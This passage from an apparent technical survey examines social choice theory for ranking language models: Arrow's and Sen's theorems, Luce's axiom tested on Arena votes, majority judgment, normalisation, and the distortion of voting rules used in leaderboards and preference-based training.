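Adding a model can also change the order of the others on real benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average place for accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Such swaps occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects, probably in part because models are often nearly tied when their average place is based on only three measures.

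HELM's official ranking uses win rates, and Zhang and Hardt tested it in a similar way. They first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added the rest. The order of the top models changed, even though every model's results stayed the same.

### Luce's axiom on Arena

If votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the gaps between models' scores, and so their order, would be the same whichever other models were in the pool, apart from chance. How much the pool affects Arena's rankings therefore depends on how far real votes depart from the formula.

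The formula implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one. This rule follows from a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Luce's axiom describes how people choose, whereas Arrow's similar-sounding independence condition limits how a method may combine their rankings.

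Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They expected it to fail for closely related models, because when two models differ in only a few details, the better one should win more consistently than its results against other models suggest. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

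To measure this, the researchers fitted a multiplier for the log-odds of each type of pair, with unrelated models set to 1.

| Relation between the models | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted vote share of 70% to 76%. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win each, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern.

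Correcting for these relationships hardly changed the leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related ones had little influence on the scores. The product rule therefore fails most clearly when a company wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions would measure that better than their scores.

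Arena's votes can't test Luce's axiom itself, because users always choose between two answers. Bakshi and colleagues instead had four AI judges choose from sets of two or three answers to 200 prompts. In sets with answers from model A, an unrelated model B and a third model, the odds of a judge choosing B over A were about 11% higher when the third model was a close relative of A than when it was another unrelated model. The relative took votes mostly from A, which violates the axiom.

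Much of this shift may come from combining different prompts, since related models tend to do well on the same ones. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was only about 3% and could have been due to chance, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

Xing tested more generally whether one score per model could explain Arena votes. If it could, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero:

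$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}+\ln\frac{P(B\text{ beats }C)}{P(C\text{ beats }B)}+\ln\frac{P(C\text{ beats }A)}{P(A\text{ beats }C)}=0.$$

In 15,001 votes among 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half wins (p = 0.06), and no single loop of three models stood out. A non-zero sum can occur without a majority cycle. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the sum is 2, but A beats both B and C.

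### Identical votes from different populations

A vote total also leaves out which votes came from the same person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with two imaginary populations and six models, a to f. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. The mixed population has ten equal groups, each with its own ranking.

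| | Divided population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Votes between any two models | 60% for the one earlier in the alphabet | The same |
| Bradley–Terry ranking | a, b, c, d, e, f | The same |
| Users whose favourite is a, b or c | 60% | 100% |
| Users whose favourite is f | 40% | None |
| Where users rank f | First or last | Always fourth |

Suppose users try only the top three models on the leaderboard. Everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population find only the three models they like least. Replacing one of the top three with f would fix this, but we can't tell from the vote totals which population needs the change.

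The missing information is purely ordinal, because each population's complete rankings would show the difference without anyone saying how strongly they feel. Vote totals determine each model's average place, which is fourth for f in both populations, but not how that place varies among users. Collecting several votes from each person would help. In the divided population, for example, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers e to f, and an evaluator can see that link only if the same person votes on both pairs.

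Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to judge whether a shortlist represents its users. A list of the top $k$ models is stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, the top three are not stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all of them and the limit is one-third. The researchers propose a ranking method that comes provably close to stability, but it needs roughly $k$ comparisons from each user and has to choose the pairs as it goes, so it can't run on votes that Arena has already collected.

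They also simulated users based on Arena data, giving each user a random variation on the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of 20 prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five models. With more random variation, this instability disappeared. Differences between prompt categories could therefore make a shortlist unrepresentative, but real users ask about many topics and may not divide by category.

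Language may be another source of division. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to Arena votes from different language families. Each of the top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4, one of those five, came last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of the movement may be chance, because the study includes groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models reliably.

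An unrepresentative shortlist matters when users can choose their own model. A company that has to pick one chatbot for everyone can't satisfy both sides of a divided population, whatever shortlist it has.

### How often do the conditions fail?

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but it doesn't show that failures are common among the rankings people actually have. Gordienko and colleagues therefore argue that requiring a method to handle every possible set, a condition called unrestricted domain, is unreasonable for benchmarks, because their measures are often related.

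Majority cycles can't occur, for example, if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from brief to detailed, so that each voter has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects in HELM. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% when the rankings were random. But four of the six measures were slightly different versions of accuracy, so they were bound to agree. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share fell to 81%. In another test, majority voting produced a consistent ranking on only 40 of the 80 general machine-learning datasets, although one model beat all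 the others on 21 more.

Longer leaderboards also have more opportunities for a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of options grows. Real rankings are not random, and a cycle among models in the middle of a leaderboard needn't affect the top ranks. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in an early set of Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other model in the analysis, so it was not part of any cycle.

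Even without cycles, a Bradley–Terry ranking can depend on which models are in the pool. The five users in the earlier example have single-peaked preferences, with the models arranged A, B, C. Majority voting ranks the models A, B, C and keeps A above B if C is removed, but Bradley–Terry puts B first until C is removed. The 94% figure therefore describes how often majority voting gives a consistent ranking, not how often a Bradley–Terry leaderboard would keep its order if the pool changed.

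## Which extra information escapes the theorems, and do ratings supply it?

Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only how each person ranks the models. An average rating also uses the sizes of the ratings. But in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that if nobody can say how one person's scale relates to another's, methods that use ratings run into the same impossibility as methods that use rankings.

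### Sen's theorem

Sen assumed that the differences between one person's ratings are meaningful, but that different people's scales can't be compared. An evaluator could then shift and stretch one rater's scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and leave the others unchanged. The ratings would mean the same as before, so the ranking of the models should not change.

Suppose a rater gives A an 8 and B a 7. If we multiply all of this rater's scores by 9 and subtract 62, A gets 10 and B gets 1. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that this always works. To turn two different ratings $x_A$ and $x_B$ into any other two, $y_A$ and $y_B$, in the same order, replace every rating $x$ by $ax+b$, where

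$$a=\frac{y_A-y_B}{x_A-x_B},\qquad b=y_A-a\,x_A.$$

The stretch $a$ is positive because both pairs are in the same order. A method that ignores such changes must therefore treat each rater's narrow lead the same as a wide one. So only the order of each rater's two ratings can matter, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

The proof depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that only the ratings of A and B may decide their order. A third model's rating would add information. If the same rater gives C a 3, A's lead over B is a quarter of B's lead over C. The change of scale turns C's 3 into −35 and the leads into 9 and 36, but the ratio is still a quarter. If ratings can't be compared between raters, these ratios are all that cardinal ratings add to a ranking, and calculating one requires at least three models.

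The average rating meets all of Arrow's conditions, including independence, but the ranking it produces can change when one rater's scale changes. If one rater gives A 8 and B 7, and another gives A 5 and B 7, B leads by 14 to 13 in total. Tripling the first rater's scores puts A ahead by 29 to 28. Anyone who trusts the original total assumes that a point means the same to both raters.

### What each kind of comparison permits

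Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out which methods become possible when some comparisons between people are allowed. They describe each kind of comparison by the changes of scale that must leave the ranking unchanged. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reviews this approach.

| What can be compared between raters | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Example of a method this permits |
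|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shifting and stretching each rater's scale separately | One rater decides |
| Levels | Relabelling all raters' grades in the same way, keeping their order | Lowest or median rating |
| Differences | Shifting each scale separately, stretching all scales equally | Sum of the ratings |
| Distance from a fixed zero, as a ratio | Stretching each scale separately | Product of the ratings |

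These methods can disagree. Suppose three users rate two models:

| | Ratings | Lowest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 2 | 2 | 20 | 162 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 5 | 17 | 180 |

Maximin ranks by the lowest rating, and it favours B. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest rating, then the third-lowest, and so on. Neither method needs evenly spaced grades. If every 9 became a 7, B would still have the higher minimum, but it would now also have the higher sum, 17 to 16.

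Both methods do need shared levels. If the third user is strict and would have given 7 and 10 on the other users' scale, A has the higher minimum, 7 to 6. The correction adds five points to each model's sum, so A still leads by three.

On a real leaderboard, almost every model will get the lowest grade from someone, so maximin would tie almost all of them. If all models had the same number of ratings, leximin would then rank the model with the fewest lowest grades first.

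Ranking models by the sum of their ratings requires only that differences between ratings be comparable across raters. It is also the only method that treats raters equally, ranks A above B whenever everyone rates A higher, and keeps the same ranking when a different constant is added to each rater's ratings. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the short proof to the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose two raters give A 2 and 9, and give B 5 and 6, so both models total 11. Subtracting 2 from the first rater's ratings and 6 from the second's leaves A with 0 and 3, and B with 3 and 0. A method that treats the raters equally must call this a tie. Since the subtractions can't change the ranking, the models must also tie on the original ratings.

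With more users, if two models have equal totals, repeating the same steps after sorting each model's ratings reduces all the ratings to zero. If A has the larger total, we can lower all of A's ratings by the same amount until the totals match. This lowered version ties with B, and everyone prefers the original A to it, so A ranks above B.

The product works in a similar way, because taking logarithms turns a stretch into a shift:

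$$\ln(bx)=\ln b+\ln x.$$

Tripling the third user's ratings triples both products, so B keeps its lead. But the product needs a meaningful zero, because adding five points to each of the third user's ratings puts A ahead, 567 to 360. John Nash used a product in his 1950 theory of bargaining, where zero is what each person gets if the talks fail. For a chatbot, zero might be how well off the user is without an answer, which a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't record. The product also can't rank a model that leaves some users worse off than having no answer would.

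If both levels and differences are comparable, more methods become possible, such as giving extra weight to the lowest ratings. Blackorby and Bossert describe a 1978 result that narrows the choice by adding two requirements. When comparing two models, the ranking must ignore anyone who rates them equally, and it must not always favour those who are better off. The only methods left are leximin and those that rank a model higher whenever its ratings have a larger sum.

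### Shared grades without intensities

People may agree on what "good" means without agreeing on how much better "excellent" is. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment, a voting method they first published in 2007, for this situation. Voters grade every option in words, and an option's majority grade is its median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even.

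| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First user | Excellent | Very good |
| Second user | Good | Acceptable |
| Third user | Poor | Excellent |
| Majority grade | Good | Very good |

B wins on median grade, although two of the three users prefer A. Grades and votes pick different winners here regardless of how strongly the users prefer one to the other, because the order of the medians stays the same however far apart the grades are.

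Majority judgment avoids Arrow's theorem because grades contain more information than a ranking. A user who finds model A excellent and model B very good ranks them the same way as a user who finds A acceptable and B poor, but majority judgment treats the two users' grades differently. Adding model C can't change the order of A and B unless users change the grades they give A or B.

Medians often tie. Balinski and Laraki break ties by removing one copy of the shared median grade from each tied option and finding the median again, repeating until the medians differ. With thousands of ratings, a model with more grades above the shared median grade than below it then beats one with more below than above.

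The method still relies on voters using the words the same way. Written definitions may not ensure this, as they didn't in the student paper competition. Standards can also change, as the rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena showed.

### Are chatbot ratings comparable?

PRISM showed that people often rate identical answers differently. But a leaderboard doesn't need every pair of raters to be comparable if their rating habits average out.

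Suppose every rater grades both models, so that strictness cancels. Let $D_i$ be how much better rater $i$ finds A than B, in a unit we accept as common to everyone, and let $a_i$ be the number of points this rater uses per unit. A's average lead in points is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iD_i=\bar a\,\bar D+\operatorname{cov}(a_i,D_i),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar D$ are averages and the last term is the covariance, which is zero if a rater's use of the scale is unrelated to which model they prefer. In that case the average rating gives the right order, even though individual scales differ.

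If the number of points raters use per unit is related to which chatbot they prefer, average ratings can put the chatbots in the wrong order. For example, suppose 60% of raters find A one unit better and use one point per unit, while 40% find B one unit better and use two points per unit. A is better by 0.2 units on average, but B's average rating is 0.2 points higher.

No experiment can decide which unit counts as common to everyone. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave this to an "ethical observer", who chooses comparable values for everyone before applying a method, and they note that other observers may disagree. Arrow doubted comparisons between people but described one way to make them, by judging whether it would be better to be yourself in one situation or another person in a different one. An evaluator could ask, for instance, whether it is better to be a student with A's answer or an engineer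 with B's.

The problem is different when one AI judge grades every answer, because the prompts take the place of the voters. The judge's standards may still vary by subject. If it is stricter about poems than about maths, and every model answers every prompt, each model loses the same number of points, so the averages keep their order, but the order of the medians could change.

Averages are more vulnerable to a judge that uses the whole scale for maths answers but gives nearly every poem a 7 or an 8, because the maths scores then largely decide the ranking. Even if a judge applies consistent standards for quality, its ratings don't show whether a point lost on a medical question matters as much as a point lost on a poem.

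### When the scores come from different tests

Benchmarks that combine several tests make the same assumption when they average the scores. Zhang and Hardt call these benchmarks "cardinal" and call those that combine only the rankings from each test "ordinal". They note that Arrow's theorem applies only to ordinal benchmarks, but that the scores in cardinal benchmarks are hard to compare, because a one-point gain may be much easier on one test than on another.

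Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, raise the same objection to adding up accuracy and efficiency, since an evaluator would first have to decide how many percentage points of accuracy a second is worth. They also measured how much each kind of ranking depends on which systems are compared. Starting with two random systems from GLUE, a set of language tests, they added the others one at a time and checked whether the systems already ranked changed order. This happened about eight times per run on average with the Borda count and never with average scores.

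To test cardinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers stays unchanged, a model's expected score goes from $s$ to

$$s'=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where $p$ is the score for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, scores of 90% and 80% become 70% and 65% when half the answers are random. The models keep their order on that test, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. This is the change of scale in Sen's theorem, applied to one test at a time. If A leads by 10 points on this test and B leads by 6 on another, the noise is enough to put B ahead on average.

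Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change each ranking most. Even when at least a tenth of the answers on every test stayed unchanged, some model could move by 18% to 71% of the leaderboard's length, depending on the benchmark. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open models, one of 100 models could still move about 45 places when at least half the answers stayed unchanged. These are worst cases, and ordinary noise would change the rankings less.

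The benchmarks whose tests disagreed most about the models were also the most sensitive. Across seven cardinal benchmarks and three controls, disagreement had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that could swap places. The correlation is partly built in, because changing the tests' weights can't alter the order if all the tests rank the models alike. The noise nearly removes some tests from the average, so the result mostly shows how much these rankings depend on each test's weight.

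Ordinal benchmarks are immune to this kind of noise but sensitive to new models. Zhang and Hardt's test of adding weaker models to the top fifth, described earlier for HELM, covered 11 ordinal benchmarks. On more than half of them, some top model could move by at least half the length of the top-fifth list. For seven of the 11, half the list is only two places, because they rank just 26 image generators and the top fifth has about five models. The correlation between disagreement and sensitivity was weaker for the ordinal benchmarks, at 0.61.

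### Normalising brings back the pool

An evaluator who doubts that raters use the same scale can rescale each rater's scores so that the rater's lowest-scored model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The rescaled scores don't change when a rater's original scale is shifted or stretched, so they meet Sen's requirement. But the order of two models can then depend on the scores of a third.

Suppose two raters give A 10, B 8 and C 0, and one rater gives A 7, B 10 and C 6.

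| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original total | 27 | 26 | 6 |
| Normalised total without C | 2 | 1 | – |
| Normalised total with C | 2.25 | 2.6 | 0 |

Without C, normalising turns each rater's scores into a vote, and A wins by 2 to 1. With C included, A gets 1, 1 and 0.25 from the three raters and B gets 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so B wins by 2.6 to 2.25. The winner changes even though all three raters put C last and nobody changed a rating.

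D'Aspremont and Gevers report that Arrow made this objection to normalising. But C is relevant in one sense. Its ratings show that the two raters who prefer A see little difference between A and B compared with how far both are from C, while the third rater places A much closer to C than to B. Calculating this ratio of differences takes three models, so a method that ignores C can't use it.

If every rater grades the same two sample answers, as with anchoring vignettes, an evaluator can use this information without making the scale depend on the pool. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly note that Arrow's objection is weaker if the worst outcome each person can imagine is always among the options.

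A weaker form of independence is also compatible with normalising. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1999 that normalised sums follow from a short list of conditions for choices that can include lotteries. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, removing an option must not change the order of the remaining options if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over those remaining options. This condition doesn't cover removing C, because everyone finds C worse than A and B.

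### Exaggerated ratings

Raters can exaggerate even when their scales are comparable. Suppose nine people rate B one point above A, and a tenth thinks A deserves an 8 and B a 7 but gives them 10 and 1. That nine-point gap cancels the other nine ratings, and the models tie. In a pairwise vote, B would win nine to one, because the tenth person couldn't give A more than one vote.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no design removes this problem entirely. If a method picks one winner from three or more possible winners without using chance, either one person controls the result or someone has no ballot that is best whatever the others do. The theorem covers ratings as well as rankings. A majority vote between two models escapes it, because voting for the model you prefer is always best. But a leaderboard built from many such votes doesn't, since a fan of A could vote against A's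 closest rival whenever that rival faces a third model. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names.

Medians limit the effect of exaggeration, which is one reason Balinski and Laraki chose them. If a model's median is 7, a rater who gave it an 8 can't raise the median by changing the 8 to a 10. But a rater can still raise the median by exaggerating if their own grade is the median. If two others give a model a 6 and a 9, a third rater can raise its median from 8 to 9 by giving it a 10 instead of an 8.

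How much manipulation matters depends on who the raters are. D'Aspremont and Gevers distinguish political decisions, where people may try to manipulate the result, from an observer's attempt to judge what is best. Paid annotators who don't know which model wrote an answer have little reason to exaggerate their ratings, but visitors to a public site may do so to help a favourite company.

Developers can manipulate a ranking even if every rater is honest. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and training a model on one of them as manipulation. If the benchmark averages scores across ten datasets, raising a model's score on one from 50% to 100% raises its average by five points. In an ordinal benchmark, the same improvement helps only if the model overtakes a rival on that dataset.

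### Ordinal ways out

Methods for training chatbots on human feedback often have no grades to use. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. An evaluator without grades has to give up one of Arrow's conditions instead.

Conitzer and colleagues say the usual choice is to weaken independence, as the Borda count does. The Borda count avoids explicit comparisons between people, but it still treats a step in one person's ranking as equal to a step in everyone else's. D'Aspremont and Gevers warn that comparisons made this way are unlikely to be suitable for judging people's welfare.

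In one example, three selfish people share a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. Both the Borda count and majority voting favour the division that gives the first person least, because the other two prefer it. Adding up how much each person values their share, on a scale comparable across people, could favour a more equal division if an extra slice is worth more to someone who has little.

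Philosophers still debate whether collective choice needs comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that it does not need comparisons of welfare specifically, but defends a broader version of the claim that it needs interpersonal comparisons.

Another option is to accept a partial ranking. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three algorithms for training neural networks on speed and performance. On each of eight test problems, they ranked one algorithm above another only if it was better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. Otherwise they left the pair unranked. They then looked for the partial ranking most typical of the eight problems. This could work for chatbots compared on two or three measures, but if the ranking required thousands of users to agree, hardly any pair of models would be ranked.

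Gordienko and colleagues keep the complete ranking and drop the requirement that a method must handle every possible set of rankings. They prove or cite results showing that majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions if the rankings fit any of three patterns:

- **Single-peaked:** every voter's ranking fits the same line of models, as described earlier.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter ranks one of the groups entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which.
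- **Nearly unanimous:** no two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two patterns also require an odd number of voters. In one single-peaked example from HELM, the voters are three measures, accuracy, speed and brevity, which rank three models on questions about human ageing. A later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The earlier GPT-4 beat each of the others on two of the three measures, so it came first by majority vote.

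Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and for 46.5% of them at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. The result depended heavily on how similar the measures were. The table shows how often two of the patterns held in a single subject when there were three measures.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% |
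| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% |

The patterns are therefore most reliable when the measures nearly duplicate one another and so leave little disagreement to resolve. The patterns also became less common as the number of models grew, and the random sets in this test had only three to five models.

A benchmark can have a clear majority ranking even when none of the patterns holds. Only four of the 80 general machine-learning datasets mentioned earlier fitted a pattern, but many more had a consistent majority ranking. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This group was smaller than the full set of models for 18 of the 19 datasets without an overall winner.

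An evaluator could apply the majority test to Arena's vote totals, but checking for the three patterns would require each user's ranking of the models, which Arena's votes rarely provide.

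## How much is lost by keeping only votes?

An evaluator with only votes can still rank the models, but the top-ranked model may give people much less value than another. Researchers measure this loss by distortion. A voting rule's distortion is the average value of the best option divided by the average value of the option the rule picks, for the population that makes this ratio largest. If a rule has a distortion of 2, its choice can be half as good as the best one.

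Suppose each person divides one unit of value between models A and B.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of people | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| 49% of people | 0 | 1 | B |
| Everyone | 0.26 on average | 0.74 on average | A wins 51 to 49 |

A wins, but B's average value is about 2.8 times A's. When each person's values for the two options sum to 1, this ratio can't exceed 3, because at least half the people vote for the winner and value it at 0.5 or more. The winner's average is therefore at least 0.25, and the loser's is at most 0.75. If the values don't have to sum to 1, the ratio has no limit. For example, if the 51% valued A at 0.01 and B at 0, B's average would be 96 times A's.

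Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang cite earlier results showing that, with error-free votes, the distortion of any rule that picks its winner without using chance grows at least with the square of the number of options. The Borda count has infinite distortion, and the best rule by this measure counts only first choices, a method few voting theorists recommend. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang consider these results unreasonably pessimistic.

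### How errors carry intensity

Votes can carry some information about intensity if voters make mistakes, because mistakes are more common when two options are close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that mistakes follow the logistic curve described earlier, with values from 0 to 1 and the same slope, $\beta$, for everyone. A slope of 1 per point on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 9.

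With that slope, B wins the example above. The 51% see a difference of only 0.02, so they vote almost at random and choose A 54.5% of the time. The other 49% almost always choose B, so A gets 28% of all votes. A wins only if $\beta$ is above about 196, which would make the 51% choose A about 98% of the time despite the small difference.

With the straight-line voting described earlier, vote shares would fully reflect how strongly people prefer each option. Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia pointed this out in 2011 for people who vote for each option with a probability equal to its value. In the example, A would get 26% of the votes and B 74%, matching their average values. Votes that follow a logistic curve understate large differences because the curve flattens out.

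### What the best voting rule still loses

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang use this flattening to construct a population on which every voting rule fails. For example, suppose $\beta$ is 4 and there are many options, one of them special. In the population, 17% of people value the special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 83% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The special option has an average value of 0.17, and each of the others has 0.083.

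In a vote between the special option and any other, the minority choose the special one 98% of the time and the majority choose it 40% of the time, so it gets 50% of the votes overall. Votes between two ordinary options also split evenly. If each person votes only once, no rule can identify the special option, even with unlimited votes. No rule can therefore do better than picking at random, which gets about half the achievable value.

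As the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

A rule called maximal lotteries achieves this distortion, and no rule can guarantee a smaller one when there are many models. It is based on a game in which two players each secretly name a model and score its margin of votes over the other player's model. The rule picks a model at random, using the probabilities that an optimal player would use. It always picks a model that beats all the others, and in a three-way cycle with equal margins it gives each model a one-third chance.

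The Borda count, which gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit, has a higher distortion than maximal lotteries. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula above and, for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$, which is twice that of maximal lotteries.

| $\beta$ | Votes for an option better by the full range | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Distortion of the Borda count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
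| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 4.50 | 20.3 |

These bounds apply to Arena if each voter stands for a random user with a random prompt. The risk depends on $\beta$, which Arena's vote totals can't separate from the size of the differences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang also prove that the Borda count can lose almost all of the value if some pairs of models meet far more often than others. They worry about this because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena gives frequent pairings less weight, which should reduce the problem.

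All of these results assume that people's values are comparable and that errors measure intensity, and both assumptions can fail, as described earlier.

### When training on votes goes wrong

Training a chatbot on votes can lose far more than ranking chatbots by votes, because developers usually keep the trained model close to the one they started with. Suppose a large majority value answer a at $1/\beta$, b at 0 and c at 1, while a tiny minority value only b. Nearly every vote compares a or b with c, and the majority almost always choose c. The order of a and b then depends on the few votes they win, and the minority's votes can put b ahead.

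With a $\beta$ of 9, a minority of 0.05% is enough, even though a's average value is about 220 times b's. This would do little harm on a leaderboard, because c, the best option, comes first. But if the starting model almost never writes c, training moves it towards b rather than a. The possible loss grows exponentially with $\beta$.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new analysis limits the size of the fitted scores. In a typical case the distortion then grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. If the frequencies differ by at most a factor of ten, $B$ is at most 2.3.

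When the two sets match, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually cause training on votes to fail.

### Losses outside the worst case

Distortion describes the worst possible population, and real populations may be much easier to serve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a better bound for cases in which one option suits nearly everyone. Suppose people value their own favourites at 0.80 on average, and the best single option at 0.75. With a $\beta$ of 4 and unlimited votes, maximal lotteries must then achieve at least 0.70, whereas the worst-case bound alone would guarantee only 0.36.

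They also measured the loss in two experiments, using ratings as the true values. The first used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learning methods received only one simulated, error-free vote per person and used these votes to choose how often to serve each coffee. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

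| Distortion for the worst-served group | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries, same mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Method that uses group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For error-free votes, the theoretical bound on the loss is infinite, yet in two experiments the best mix for the worst-served group was only 28% and 36% better than the one maximal lotteries produced. However, Brodkey and colleagues required every mix to stay fairly close to equal shares, which limited how badly a method could do. The first experiment used real people but no chatbots, and the second used chatbot-style answers but no human ratings.

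### Is comparing less noisy than scoring?

Losing intensity of preference matters only if ratings would have measured it well. If people make fewer mistakes comparing responses than scoring them, votes may be more useful even though they record less.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them to score items or compare pairs. To measure errors in the same way, they converted the scores into votes and counted a tie as half an error. The table shows the figures from their follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

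| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
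| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choosing between the items in a pair produced fewer errors than giving each item a number in six of the seven tasks, and took less time in all seven. The times are for whole tasks, so they don't show how long each judgment took.

None of the tasks involved chatbots. The last two are the most similar to judging a chatbot's answers because they ask for opinions. They have no correct answer, so "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. The two methods differed by only 2 percentage points on one of these tasks and 4 on the other, with each method ahead on one. The 2014 paper reported somewhat different figures, with comparing ahead on all seven tasks and a scoring error of 46% for city distances.

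Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time for the spelling, distance and piano tasks. On all three, the order based on votes was closer to the truth than the order based on scores. For city distances, the Kendall correlation with the correct order was 0.55 for votes and 0.09 for scores. The 0.09 fits the 46% scoring error from 2014 much better than the 20% in the later paper, so the distance result should be read with some caution.

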